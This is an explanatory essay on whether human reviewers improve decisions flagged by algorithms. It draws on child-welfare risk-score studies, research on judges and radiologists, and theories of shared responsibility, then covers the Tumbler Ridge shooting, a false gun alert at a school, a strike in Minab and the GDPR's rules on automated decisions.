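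If the score is above 17 and the household includes a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot influence what they conclude when they visit the family.

GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a case that illustrates what a person can add. A relative had reported a couple for neglecting their one-year-old. Their records showed past drug problems, but a visitor had found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father who had a job. The father, however, said he was using drugs again. The old records could raise the family's score, but a screener also has to weigh the recent changes, some of which suggest lower risk and others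 higher.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, a technical fault caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. Database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a long history as having none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the errors had misled the staff.

The county's staff often did not follow the displayed score when it was wrong. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators found reason to offer services in more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated, compared with 15% of the others they investigated. Cases that should have triggered the default to investigate were about equally likely to be investigated whatever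 score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful when the tool wrongly told them to investigate. They investigated 66% of all cases where the tool's default was to investigate, and 57% of those where that default was applied by mistake. Staff needed a supervisor's approval each time they overrode the default, which may have discouraged some overrides.

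The staff did use the tool, so ignoring it does not explain their resistance to its errors. Before the launch, the county investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the default, and afterwards it investigated 71%. The staff could resist the errors without noticing the fault, because they could still look up the family's history in the county's records. The fault had accidentally created the first condition for complementarity, because the staff now had information that the tool lacked.

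This is good evidence that people can protect families from broken software, but not that they improve on software that works, because De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly judged the staff's decisions against the tool's own corrected scores. The staff had also learned to read the records before they had the tool, and people who have always had a score might be less practised at it.

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine of the county's call screeners and four supervisors. After five years, the tool was still a source of tension. Workers knew details of cases that the tool lacked, and they knew that it predicted something different from what they had to decide. They also felt pressure from the organisation over how they used it.

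*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded middling scores and focused on very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much emphasis on the past. That can be a good reason to override a score, but caseworkers could also use it as an excuse in almost any case.

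### Racial gaps with and without the tool

Before Allegheny County adopted the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among families with similar scores and circumstances, the gap fell by roughly half from 6.4 points. They also estimate, with less certainty, that the tool cut the gap in how often children were taken into care within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%.

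A smaller gap is not an improvement if the decisions get worse, so the researchers also counted two kinds of apparent mistake. The figures are shares of all reports where screeners had a choice.

| Outcome | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child went into foster care within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
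| Investigated, but no child went into foster care within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, but no allegation was substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All of these rates fell. The last two rose over the same period for abuse reports, which the county had to investigate with or without the tool, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. But an investigation that doesn't lead to foster care is not necessarily a mistake, because it may have led to help that made removal unnecessary.

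Much of the narrowing came from cases with scores of 18 to 20, where the default usually applied. The gap there fell by 6 points, or about 65%, and the reduction lasted. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply when the tool arrived but later grew. The default may therefore have mattered more than the information in the scores. Two of the three researchers, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool.

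Earlier research found less of an effect. De-Arteaga and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, concluded that the tool had neither clearly reduced nor clearly worsened racial disparities. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) summarises an evaluation that found no large or consistent racial differences in the tool's effects, and reports that part of an early gain in accuracy faded. That evaluation followed cases for only 17 months, so it could easily have missed a change of three points.

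These studies compare staff who had the tool with staff who did not. The study behind the GroupLens account, by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compares the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. According to the Pulitzer Center, the tool alone would have selected two-thirds of Black children and about half of all other children if it had picked the same share of calls as the staff. Cheng and colleagues reported a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the tool alone and 9 points for the staff's decisions.

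The gap seems to have been smaller with people and the tool together than with either alone. That is complementarity only in a narrow sense, because the gap measures only equality. A county could close it by investigating everyone. It can also shrink because the county investigates more white families, which doesn't help Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues found signs that the tool had disproportionately added high-risk white families to the investigations.

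### The case that the score is biased

Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center object that the tool relies on data collected mostly about poor people. The county has records on families it helps, but a richer family with the same problems may pay for private treatment that doesn't appear in the tool's data. Black families are also more likely to be reported in the first place, which no screening tool can correct.

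A similar objection applies to what the tool predicts, removal from home, because officials and a court make that decision and can be biased. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. A model that accurately predicted those removals would reproduce the bias. It would also look accurate in any test that used removals as the right answer.

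Hospital records offer a partial check on the scores, because child protection staff do not decide which children are injured. In a Colorado county with a similar tool, higher scores were associated with more hospital visits of kinds linked to maltreatment, and this held across ethnic and income groups. The scores therefore provide information about harm, but they could still be too high for some families and too low for others.

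### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same county, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores either shown to the team or hidden, and families kept their assignment if someone reported them again.

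The tool predicted removal within two years, as in Allegheny County, but no score triggered a default decision. The score summarised the family's history and left out the new allegation. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Workers knew what information went into the score but not why a particular family's was high. They did not have to consult it, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

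Grimon and Mills then looked for the children in statewide hospital records. The table shows visits per 1,000 children in the group without the tool, and the estimated change when the tool was available. The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

| Type of hospital visit | Per 1,000 children without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
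|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 12 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six types fell, but none of the changes is significant on its own. The 21% drop in injury admissions is compatible with anything from a 43% drop to a 2% rise. An index that combines the six types fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is narrowly significant (p = 0.046). The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not this way of combining them, although other ways gave similar results. Grimon and Mills reported a 29% drop in injury admissions in an earlier abstract, for the same number of children.

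For 11% of the children in the tool group, the team tried to look up the score but couldn't because the system was temporarily unavailable. These children fared about as well as those in the group without the tool, which is reassuring, because if the assignment itself had helped families, they should have benefited too.

The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of families with or without the tool, and the tool did not make them more likely to investigate families with high scores. With the tool, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without the tool.

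Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped teams, even though they did not follow it, by saving them the work of piecing together the family's history, which left more attention for what had changed. When the tool was available, notes from the meetings mentioned siblings and custody more often and used more words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. These findings fit the explanation, but the changes in the notes were only about four percentage points each, and the trial did not test the explanation directly.

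The results on race are much weaker. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, that gap almost disappeared. But only about 170 children in the trial were Black, and the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children. Harm fell more among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, which cut the gaps in harm by half or more, but the reductions in these gaps were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but it came from a software error.

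### Would the tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool decided by itself. That would have been illegal, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score and forbids others. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened, using the children whose teams had no tool:

1. They ranked the children by score and assumed that the tool would investigate the top 30%, the same share as the teams.
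2. Where the team and the tool would have made the same choice, they used the child's actual outcome.
3. Where the team had investigated but the tool would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. This favours the tool.
4. Where the tool would have investigated but the team had not, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm the child suffered, and tried a range of values.

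Teams with the tool did better than this generous version of the tool alone, unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. But the difference was within the margin of error. The trial is fairly good evidence that the tool helped people, but only suggestive evidence that people with the tool did better than the tool alone. The paper's abstract states more confidently that the combination would outperform automation.

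They also asked whether the county should force teams to investigate the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate later came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, though the difference between the two figures is uncertain (p = 0.07). Teams that could see the score apparently learned which of these children they could safely leave alone, so requiring investigations would have added little benefit.

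Human judgement had a clearer effect on who was investigated. The tool alone would have picked significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams did, and there was no sign that the extra visits would have protected them.

### Results from other counties

A second randomised trial found that staff did follow high scores. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. The trial found no sign that access to the score widened racial disparities. The placements themselves might explain some of the drop in reports, because a child in foster care is no longer at home,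 where a neighbour might become worried and make a report.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found that a scoring tool had only modest effects in a large county in the western United States. For technical reasons, teams could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the tool, teams investigated fewer low-risk families but did not investigate more high-risk ones. The effect faded over time, even though use of the tool seemed to rise.

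This study is hard to rely on. According to its abstract, it compared mornings and afternoons before and after the launch, but according to its list of limitations, unreliable timestamps made that comparison impossible. Morning and afternoon cases also differed in ways unrelated to the tool. In one table, teams that used the tool investigated more families than teams that did not (46% against 39%), but the main analysis, which used about half as many observations, shows a difference in the opposite direction.

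Even if Haim and Vaithianathan's findings are right, they do not contradict the Colorado trial. In that trial too, the tool barely changed how often teams investigated families with a given score. The benefit appeared in hospital records, which Haim and Vaithianathan did not have.

They also conclude that following the score would have worked better, on average, than the workers' decisions. They judged both by how well they predicted removal from home, which is what the model was trained to predict. Workers, however, have to decide whether the law allows an investigation and whether a visit would help, and the model has no information about the current allegation.

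### Radiologists and judges

In other fields, people with AI often do worse than the AI would alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, as reviewing flags does.

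In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made poor use of the AI's predictions, but the patient's history, which the AI lacked, improved their assessments. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to combine the two sources properly, it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial can also override a risk score. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those judges' overrides were no better than chance. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm and met both conditions for complementarity, but an average over all the judges would have hidden them.

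People can also override scores more often for one racial group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, which found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, staff discretion made the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have.

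### What could explain the difference

The Colorado tool did not use the new allegation, so workers always had important information that the tool lacked, and they knew what it was. A radiologist and an AI, by contrast, mostly work from the same image. Grimon and Mills think the division of information between the workers and the tool may have been essential. No trial has tested this idea by giving some teams a tool that also uses the allegation. Such a tool might be more accurate but less useful to the team, because workers could no longer assume that it had missed what the caller said.

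Extra information can't be the whole explanation, because judges have it too. They can hear from the defendant and the lawyers, but most of the judges in Angelova's study used their discretion badly. Child protection workers may not get better feedback on their decisions than judges do. Before the tool, Allegheny's screeners almost never found out what happened to the families they had discussed.

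Deciding as a group might help, since a judge decides alone and the Colorado teams had to agree unanimously. Grimon and Mills found somewhat larger benefits in larger teams, but the difference could easily be chance, and team size was not randomized. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied also used teams and a tool that ignored the new allegation, but its results were unimpressive, so if their study is right, these two features are not enough to ensure good results.

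Haim and Vaithianathan tested how the presentation of a score affects decisions by comparing cases just above and just below the points where the on-screen label changed. Most of the label changes made no difference, but teams were more likely to investigate cases labeled red than cases with nearly identical scores labeled orange. Together with the effect of the default in Allegheny County, this suggests that a label or a recommendation can influence decisions in ways that the score itself does not, though it doesn't show that the decisions get better.

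The studies may disagree partly because researchers define a good decision differently. Studies of judges usually score them on the event the algorithm was built to predict, such as whether a defendant misses a court date, so anything else a judge cares about counts as error. The Colorado trial measured injuries and other harm, which its tool did not predict directly. If Grimon and Mills had instead scored the teams on how well they predicted removals, the tool would probably have scored better alone than with the teams.

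## Who is responsible when a flag leads to harm

If a child protection team like those in Colorado leaves a child in danger, the team's members, the people who built its scoring tool, and the managers who adopted the tool all had a part in the decision. Sharing a decision can weaken each party's sense of duty or its accountability, an effect called responsibility diffusion.

A weaker sense of duty, weaker accountability and a responsibility gap are three different things. A weaker sense of duty is a state of mind, as when a reviewer feels less responsible for a refusal because software flagged the claim. She may be wrong to feel that way. Weaker accountability means that nobody can make a party explain itself or put things right, as when a welfare agency sends a complaint to its software supplier and the supplier sends it back. A responsibility gap is a harm that nobody is fairly to blame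 for. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, because their makers cannot fully predict what the machines will do.

Feeling guilty, being guilty and being accountable can each occur without the others. A screener who closed a case on good evidence may feel guilty for years about a child who later died, although she did nothing wrong. A company can be accountable without being guilty when it compensates people for an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

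### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for any of them.

The invented welfare agency could easily have this problem. The analyst who sets the threshold accepts 4,950 false flags because reviewers will check them. The reviewer confirms doubtful flags because claimants can appeal. The appeals officer rarely reopens a case because the model flagged it and a reviewer confirmed it. Each relies on a check that somebody else isn't really making, and the market trader with the irregular cash deposits loses her benefit.

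Someone is probably responsible here, even though the case looks like a responsibility gap. Somebody should have noticed that the three checks depended on each other, and if nobody had that job, the head of the agency should have given it to someone. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines is also weaker for flags than it might be for a robot. The agency can't predict which honest claimants its model will flag, but it can estimate how many, and it chose to run the model anyway. A real gap would require an error that reasonable testing could not have revealed.

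### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes solve the problem of many hands by blaming whoever was closest to the accident. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. Elish calls a person a moral crumple zone if others hold them responsible for a system's action that they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, a network of ethnographers, explains that in a moral crumple zone the human takes the impact and the technological system stays intact.

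A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber for doing too little to manage the risk that safety drivers would stop paying attention. The concept of a crumple zone is useful here as a warning against blaming only the driver, but it doesn't clear her of blame.

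Sometimes the nearest person is mainly at fault. If the allegations in the Kentucky face-match case are true, the detective had the time and authority to check where Osorio had been, but didn't.

### "A person decided, so that person is responsible"

Organisations that use flags often rely on an argument like this:

1. The system only flagged the case, and a person made the decision.
2. People are responsible for decisions they make with enough knowledge and freedom.
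3. The reviewer had enough knowledge and freedom.
4. So the reviewer is responsible for the outcome.
5. So the people who designed, bought and managed the system are not.

The first premise is true of any flag-only system, and most people would accept the second. The third needs checking, and it holds only if at least four things are true of the reviewer.

The person who decides on a flag should know roughly how often the model's flags are wrong and be able to see evidence that could contradict them. She doesn't have to understand the model's mathematics. The Dutch officials who received high-scoring benefit applications without any reasons lacked part of this knowledge.

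The person who decides on a flag needs time and the authority to disagree with it. The Israeli analysts may not have had enough time if they really had to approve targets in 20 seconds. Allegheny's call screeners have limited authority to disagree, since a supervisor must approve a decision not to investigate a family with one of the highest scores.

Reviewers need protection when they disagree with a flag. A reviewer who confirms a wrong flag can point to the model, while one who clears a flagged fraudster can cite only her own judgement. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. They asked people to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the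 AI had missed it too.

The jurors were partly right, because a correct flag is a reason to look again. But juries only hear cases in which a patient was harmed. The many false flags that radiologists rightly dismiss never reach a court, so a radiologist who worries about lawsuits has a reason to accept flags that are probably wrong.

If one of these conditions is missing, the reviewer is less to blame, though not always blameless. An analyst with 20 seconds per target can still complain or refuse to approve. The more harm an approval could do, the more a reviewer should risk by refusing, so an analyst who approves lethal strikes should risk more than a clerk who delays payments by a day.

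### Why the designers and managers don't drop out

Even if all four conditions hold, step 5 doesn't follow from step 4. The inference relies on responsibility being a fixed amount, so that any share the reviewer has is unavailable to anyone else. But when two people rob a bank, each is fully responsible for the robbery. A reviewer can be to blame for not opening the market trader's invoices, and so can the manager who gave her 200 files that day.

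Each person's responsibility depends on what they controlled and could foresee. A supplier that advertises the precision its model reached on test data full of fraud cases can foresee that buyers will trust the flags too much, but not that one agency will tell its staff to skip checking the invoices. The manager who sets the workload can foresee rushed reviews, even without knowing which claimants they will harm.

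A practical objection to sharing responsibility is that everyone may wait for someone else to act. That is a reason to name an owner for each task, such as choosing the threshold, limiting the caseload, or measuring precision, rather than leave the whole burden with the reviewer.

### Do people feel less responsible when a machine is involved?

The classic evidence on diffusion of responsibility involves only people. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

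The evidence is mixed on whether people feel less control or responsibility when they share a task with a machine. In *Attribution of Intentional Agency towards Robots Reduces One's Own Sense of Agency* (2020), Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues had participants give up points to stop a balloon from bursting. Participants felt less control over the result when a small robot could also stop the balloon, but not when an air pump took the robot's place, so it may matter whether the machine seems to act on its own. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2019), Kirchkamp and Strobel had people divide money together with either a person or a computer. The type of partner made no significant difference to how responsible or guilty they felt.

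Both experiments involved a machine that could act, whereas a flag is only advice. The experiments in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* are closer to a reviewer's job, because participants classified items with a system's advice. They felt responsible broadly in proportion to how much they had actually contributed. When the system was much better than they were, they contributed little and felt less responsible.

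People who feel less responsible for a decision may have noticed that they add little to it, so the feeling isn't necessarily a bias. It does harm if it makes a reviewer skip a check that only she can make, and none of these experiments measured whether that happens.

### Does accountability make people check?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick again used a flight simulator in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). They told some students that they would have to answer for their overall performance or for a particular part of it. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

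That result conflicts with the experiments on professional pilots and on hiring, where similar measures did not help. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. Students in a laboratory are usually not accountable for anything, and welfare reviewers are probably somewhere in between.

Lerner and Tetlock's review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) helps explain why accountability has mixed effects. People think more carefully if they learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, if they don't know what the listener wants to hear, and if the listener cares how they reached the decision. If they know what the listener wants to hear, they tend to say it. A fraud reviewer who answers to a manager with a savings target may therefore confirm more flags, whether or not the evidence supports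 them. It would be better for the reviewer to answer to an auditor who picks files at random and asks what the reviewer looked at.

### Tumbler Ridge: a flag eight months before a shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school and killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen people were injured.

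OpenAI had known about one of her ChatGPT accounts since the previous June. Over several days that month, she described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but told no one outside the company.

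After the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. According to the letter, they found a breach of the rules but no "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral at the time.

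Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back missed it, and the company discovered the account only after the shooter's name became public. According to Futurism, the families argue in their lawsuits that there was no real ban to get around, because OpenAI's instructions explain how to open a new account after losing one.

The software worked as intended in June 2025. It flagged one account out of those of hundreds of millions of users, and people read what it had found. The case was missed when people decided not to report the shooter to the police.

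### Who decided not to call the police

The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's leaders overruled its experts (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the user posed "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, rejected the recommendation, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified that decision. One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", which means the plaintiff believes it but doesn't have direct proof.

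Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon says the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations concerns play no part.

Kwon's published answer covers who made the decision and why, but not whether the investigators recommended a report. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees urged managers to call the police, which supports the plaintiffs at least in part, but those employees may not have been the whole team. Internal messages from June 2025 could settle both points.

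The dispute affects who is to blame. If the plaintiffs are right, the employees who understood the danger had no authority to act on it, and it would be unfair to blame them on the grounds that "a person reviewed the account". If OpenAI is right, trained staff applied the company's threshold in good faith, and the main question is whether that threshold was reasonable, which is for whoever set it to answer.

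Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the deeper problem is self-regulation. He said the only people who look at the safety systems are the people who make money from them.

### The new threshold

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria for referrals more flexible "several months" before her letter of 26 February, with help from experts on mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have reported the account it closed in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

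OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process as of April. When the software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context. They can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules, or refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police.

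Someone can say that today's rule would have caught this case without admitting that anyone misapplied the old one. Designing a rule to catch a past case is easy, so a harder test of the new rule is how many harmless people are reported to the police under it.

Suppose a chatbot has 300 million users, 30 of whom are planning an attack. Software and reviewers together report 80% of the planners and only one in 100,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 24 correct reports and about 3,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of reports would concern a real planner. Making these reports might still be justified, because each attack could kill many people and most police visits do far less harm. But the harm from wrong reports would fall on people who write violent fiction or confide frightening thoughts to a chatbot.

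*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline. Without earlier figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the new criteria made. The number of referrals also doesn't show how many accounts the reviewers cleared or what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on violence prevention in early 2027.

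### The lawsuits

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026). Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California that month. Thirty more plaintiffs, including students, teachers and a principal who were at the school, sued on 2 September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby said the new suits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

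The province filed its own suit later in September, arguing that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The call would have prevented it only if the police had acted on it and their action had still made a difference eight months later. A reviewer can be wrong not to report a threat even if the report would have changed nothing, but a court usually won't award damages unless the failure contributed to the harm.

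OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases. It argued in September that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also says it had no legal duty to warn anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, the company denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

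The comparison is weak for most ChatGPT users, whom no employee will ever read about, but stronger for an account that a dozen employees have read and discussed. A duty that begins with such a review could reward a company for reviewing less, because the company can't have ignored a threat it never read. A court could avoid this by also considering what the company should have known.

OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that the company also says her use of ChatGPT fell by over 90% after she complained about its newer models. The refusals help OpenAI answer the accusation that its chatbot assisted her. But if many of them came from the second account, the plaintiffs can ask why they didn't lead anyone to look at that account.

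On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the conversations secret. She ordered their release on 8 December, with narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The court had not yet ruled on the motion to dismiss, so it had not decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

A reviewer can also make the right decision and fail to stop the harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's software, which searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him and found no weapon.

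According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's safety department reviewed the alert, saw that there was no gun and cancelled it. The principal did not realise it had been cancelled and reported it to the officer stationed at the school, who called the local police for support. The police were therefore called over an alert that the safety department had already correctly cancelled.

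Omnilert said the process had worked as intended, and the superintendent of schools said the software had done its job by prompting a human check. Both statements are defensible about one part of the process, but neither helps the student. When an alert goes to several people at once, its cancellation should reach all of them, ideally before anyone can call the police. It would be harsh to put most of the blame on a principal who believed there was a gun at her school, and better to ask who designed a procedure in which she could receive the alert but miss the cancellation.

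### The strike on a school in Minab

In the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, a strike hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that includes AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

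Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

The fact that a human made the final decision doesn't settle who is responsible, because that person may not have known how old the intelligence was or had time to check it. Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. But many people may have worked in parallel, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school.

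The officials' explanations could all be true at once. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have processed it correctly and still presented the school as a target. A reviewer who looked at the same outdated images would have agreed. To assign blame, investigators would need to find out who was supposed to keep the intelligence current, who received the warnings, and whether the person who approved the strike saw them.

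## What the law counts as human involvement

Regulators often have to decide whether a person made a decision at all. European data protection law limits the decisions that software may make alone, but many of those limits don't apply when there is meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful only if the person really assesses the case and can change the result. An organisation that uses flags therefore has a legal reason to employ reviewers, whether or not they improve its decisions.

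The market trader's claim can show how the rules differ. The invented agency's model flags her irregular cash deposits, and its computer immediately puts her payment on hold. A week later a reviewer refuses the claim. In one version he has read her invoices and found them unconvincing, and in the other he confirmed her flag in a batch of 50 without opening her file.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban on such decisions, so it protects people even if they don't know they have it.

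The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. A country could therefore let the agency refuse claims automatically, but only by passing a law that also lets claimants reach a human and challenge the result.

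If the reviewer read the trader's invoices, Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover his refusal, but the regulation's general duties, such as keeping data accurate and treating people fairly, still apply. If he confirmed her flag as part of a batch, the agency could try to argue that a person still made the decision. European regulators rejected that argument in 2018. Their guidance requires human oversight to be more than "a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

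When drivers challenged Uber's decisions to remove them from the platform, the company argued in court that members of its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand after a fraud signal. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown these checks to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*. The court therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point, as the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) explains. The ruling matters for systems that flag cases because the court expected the company to show that its reviews were real.

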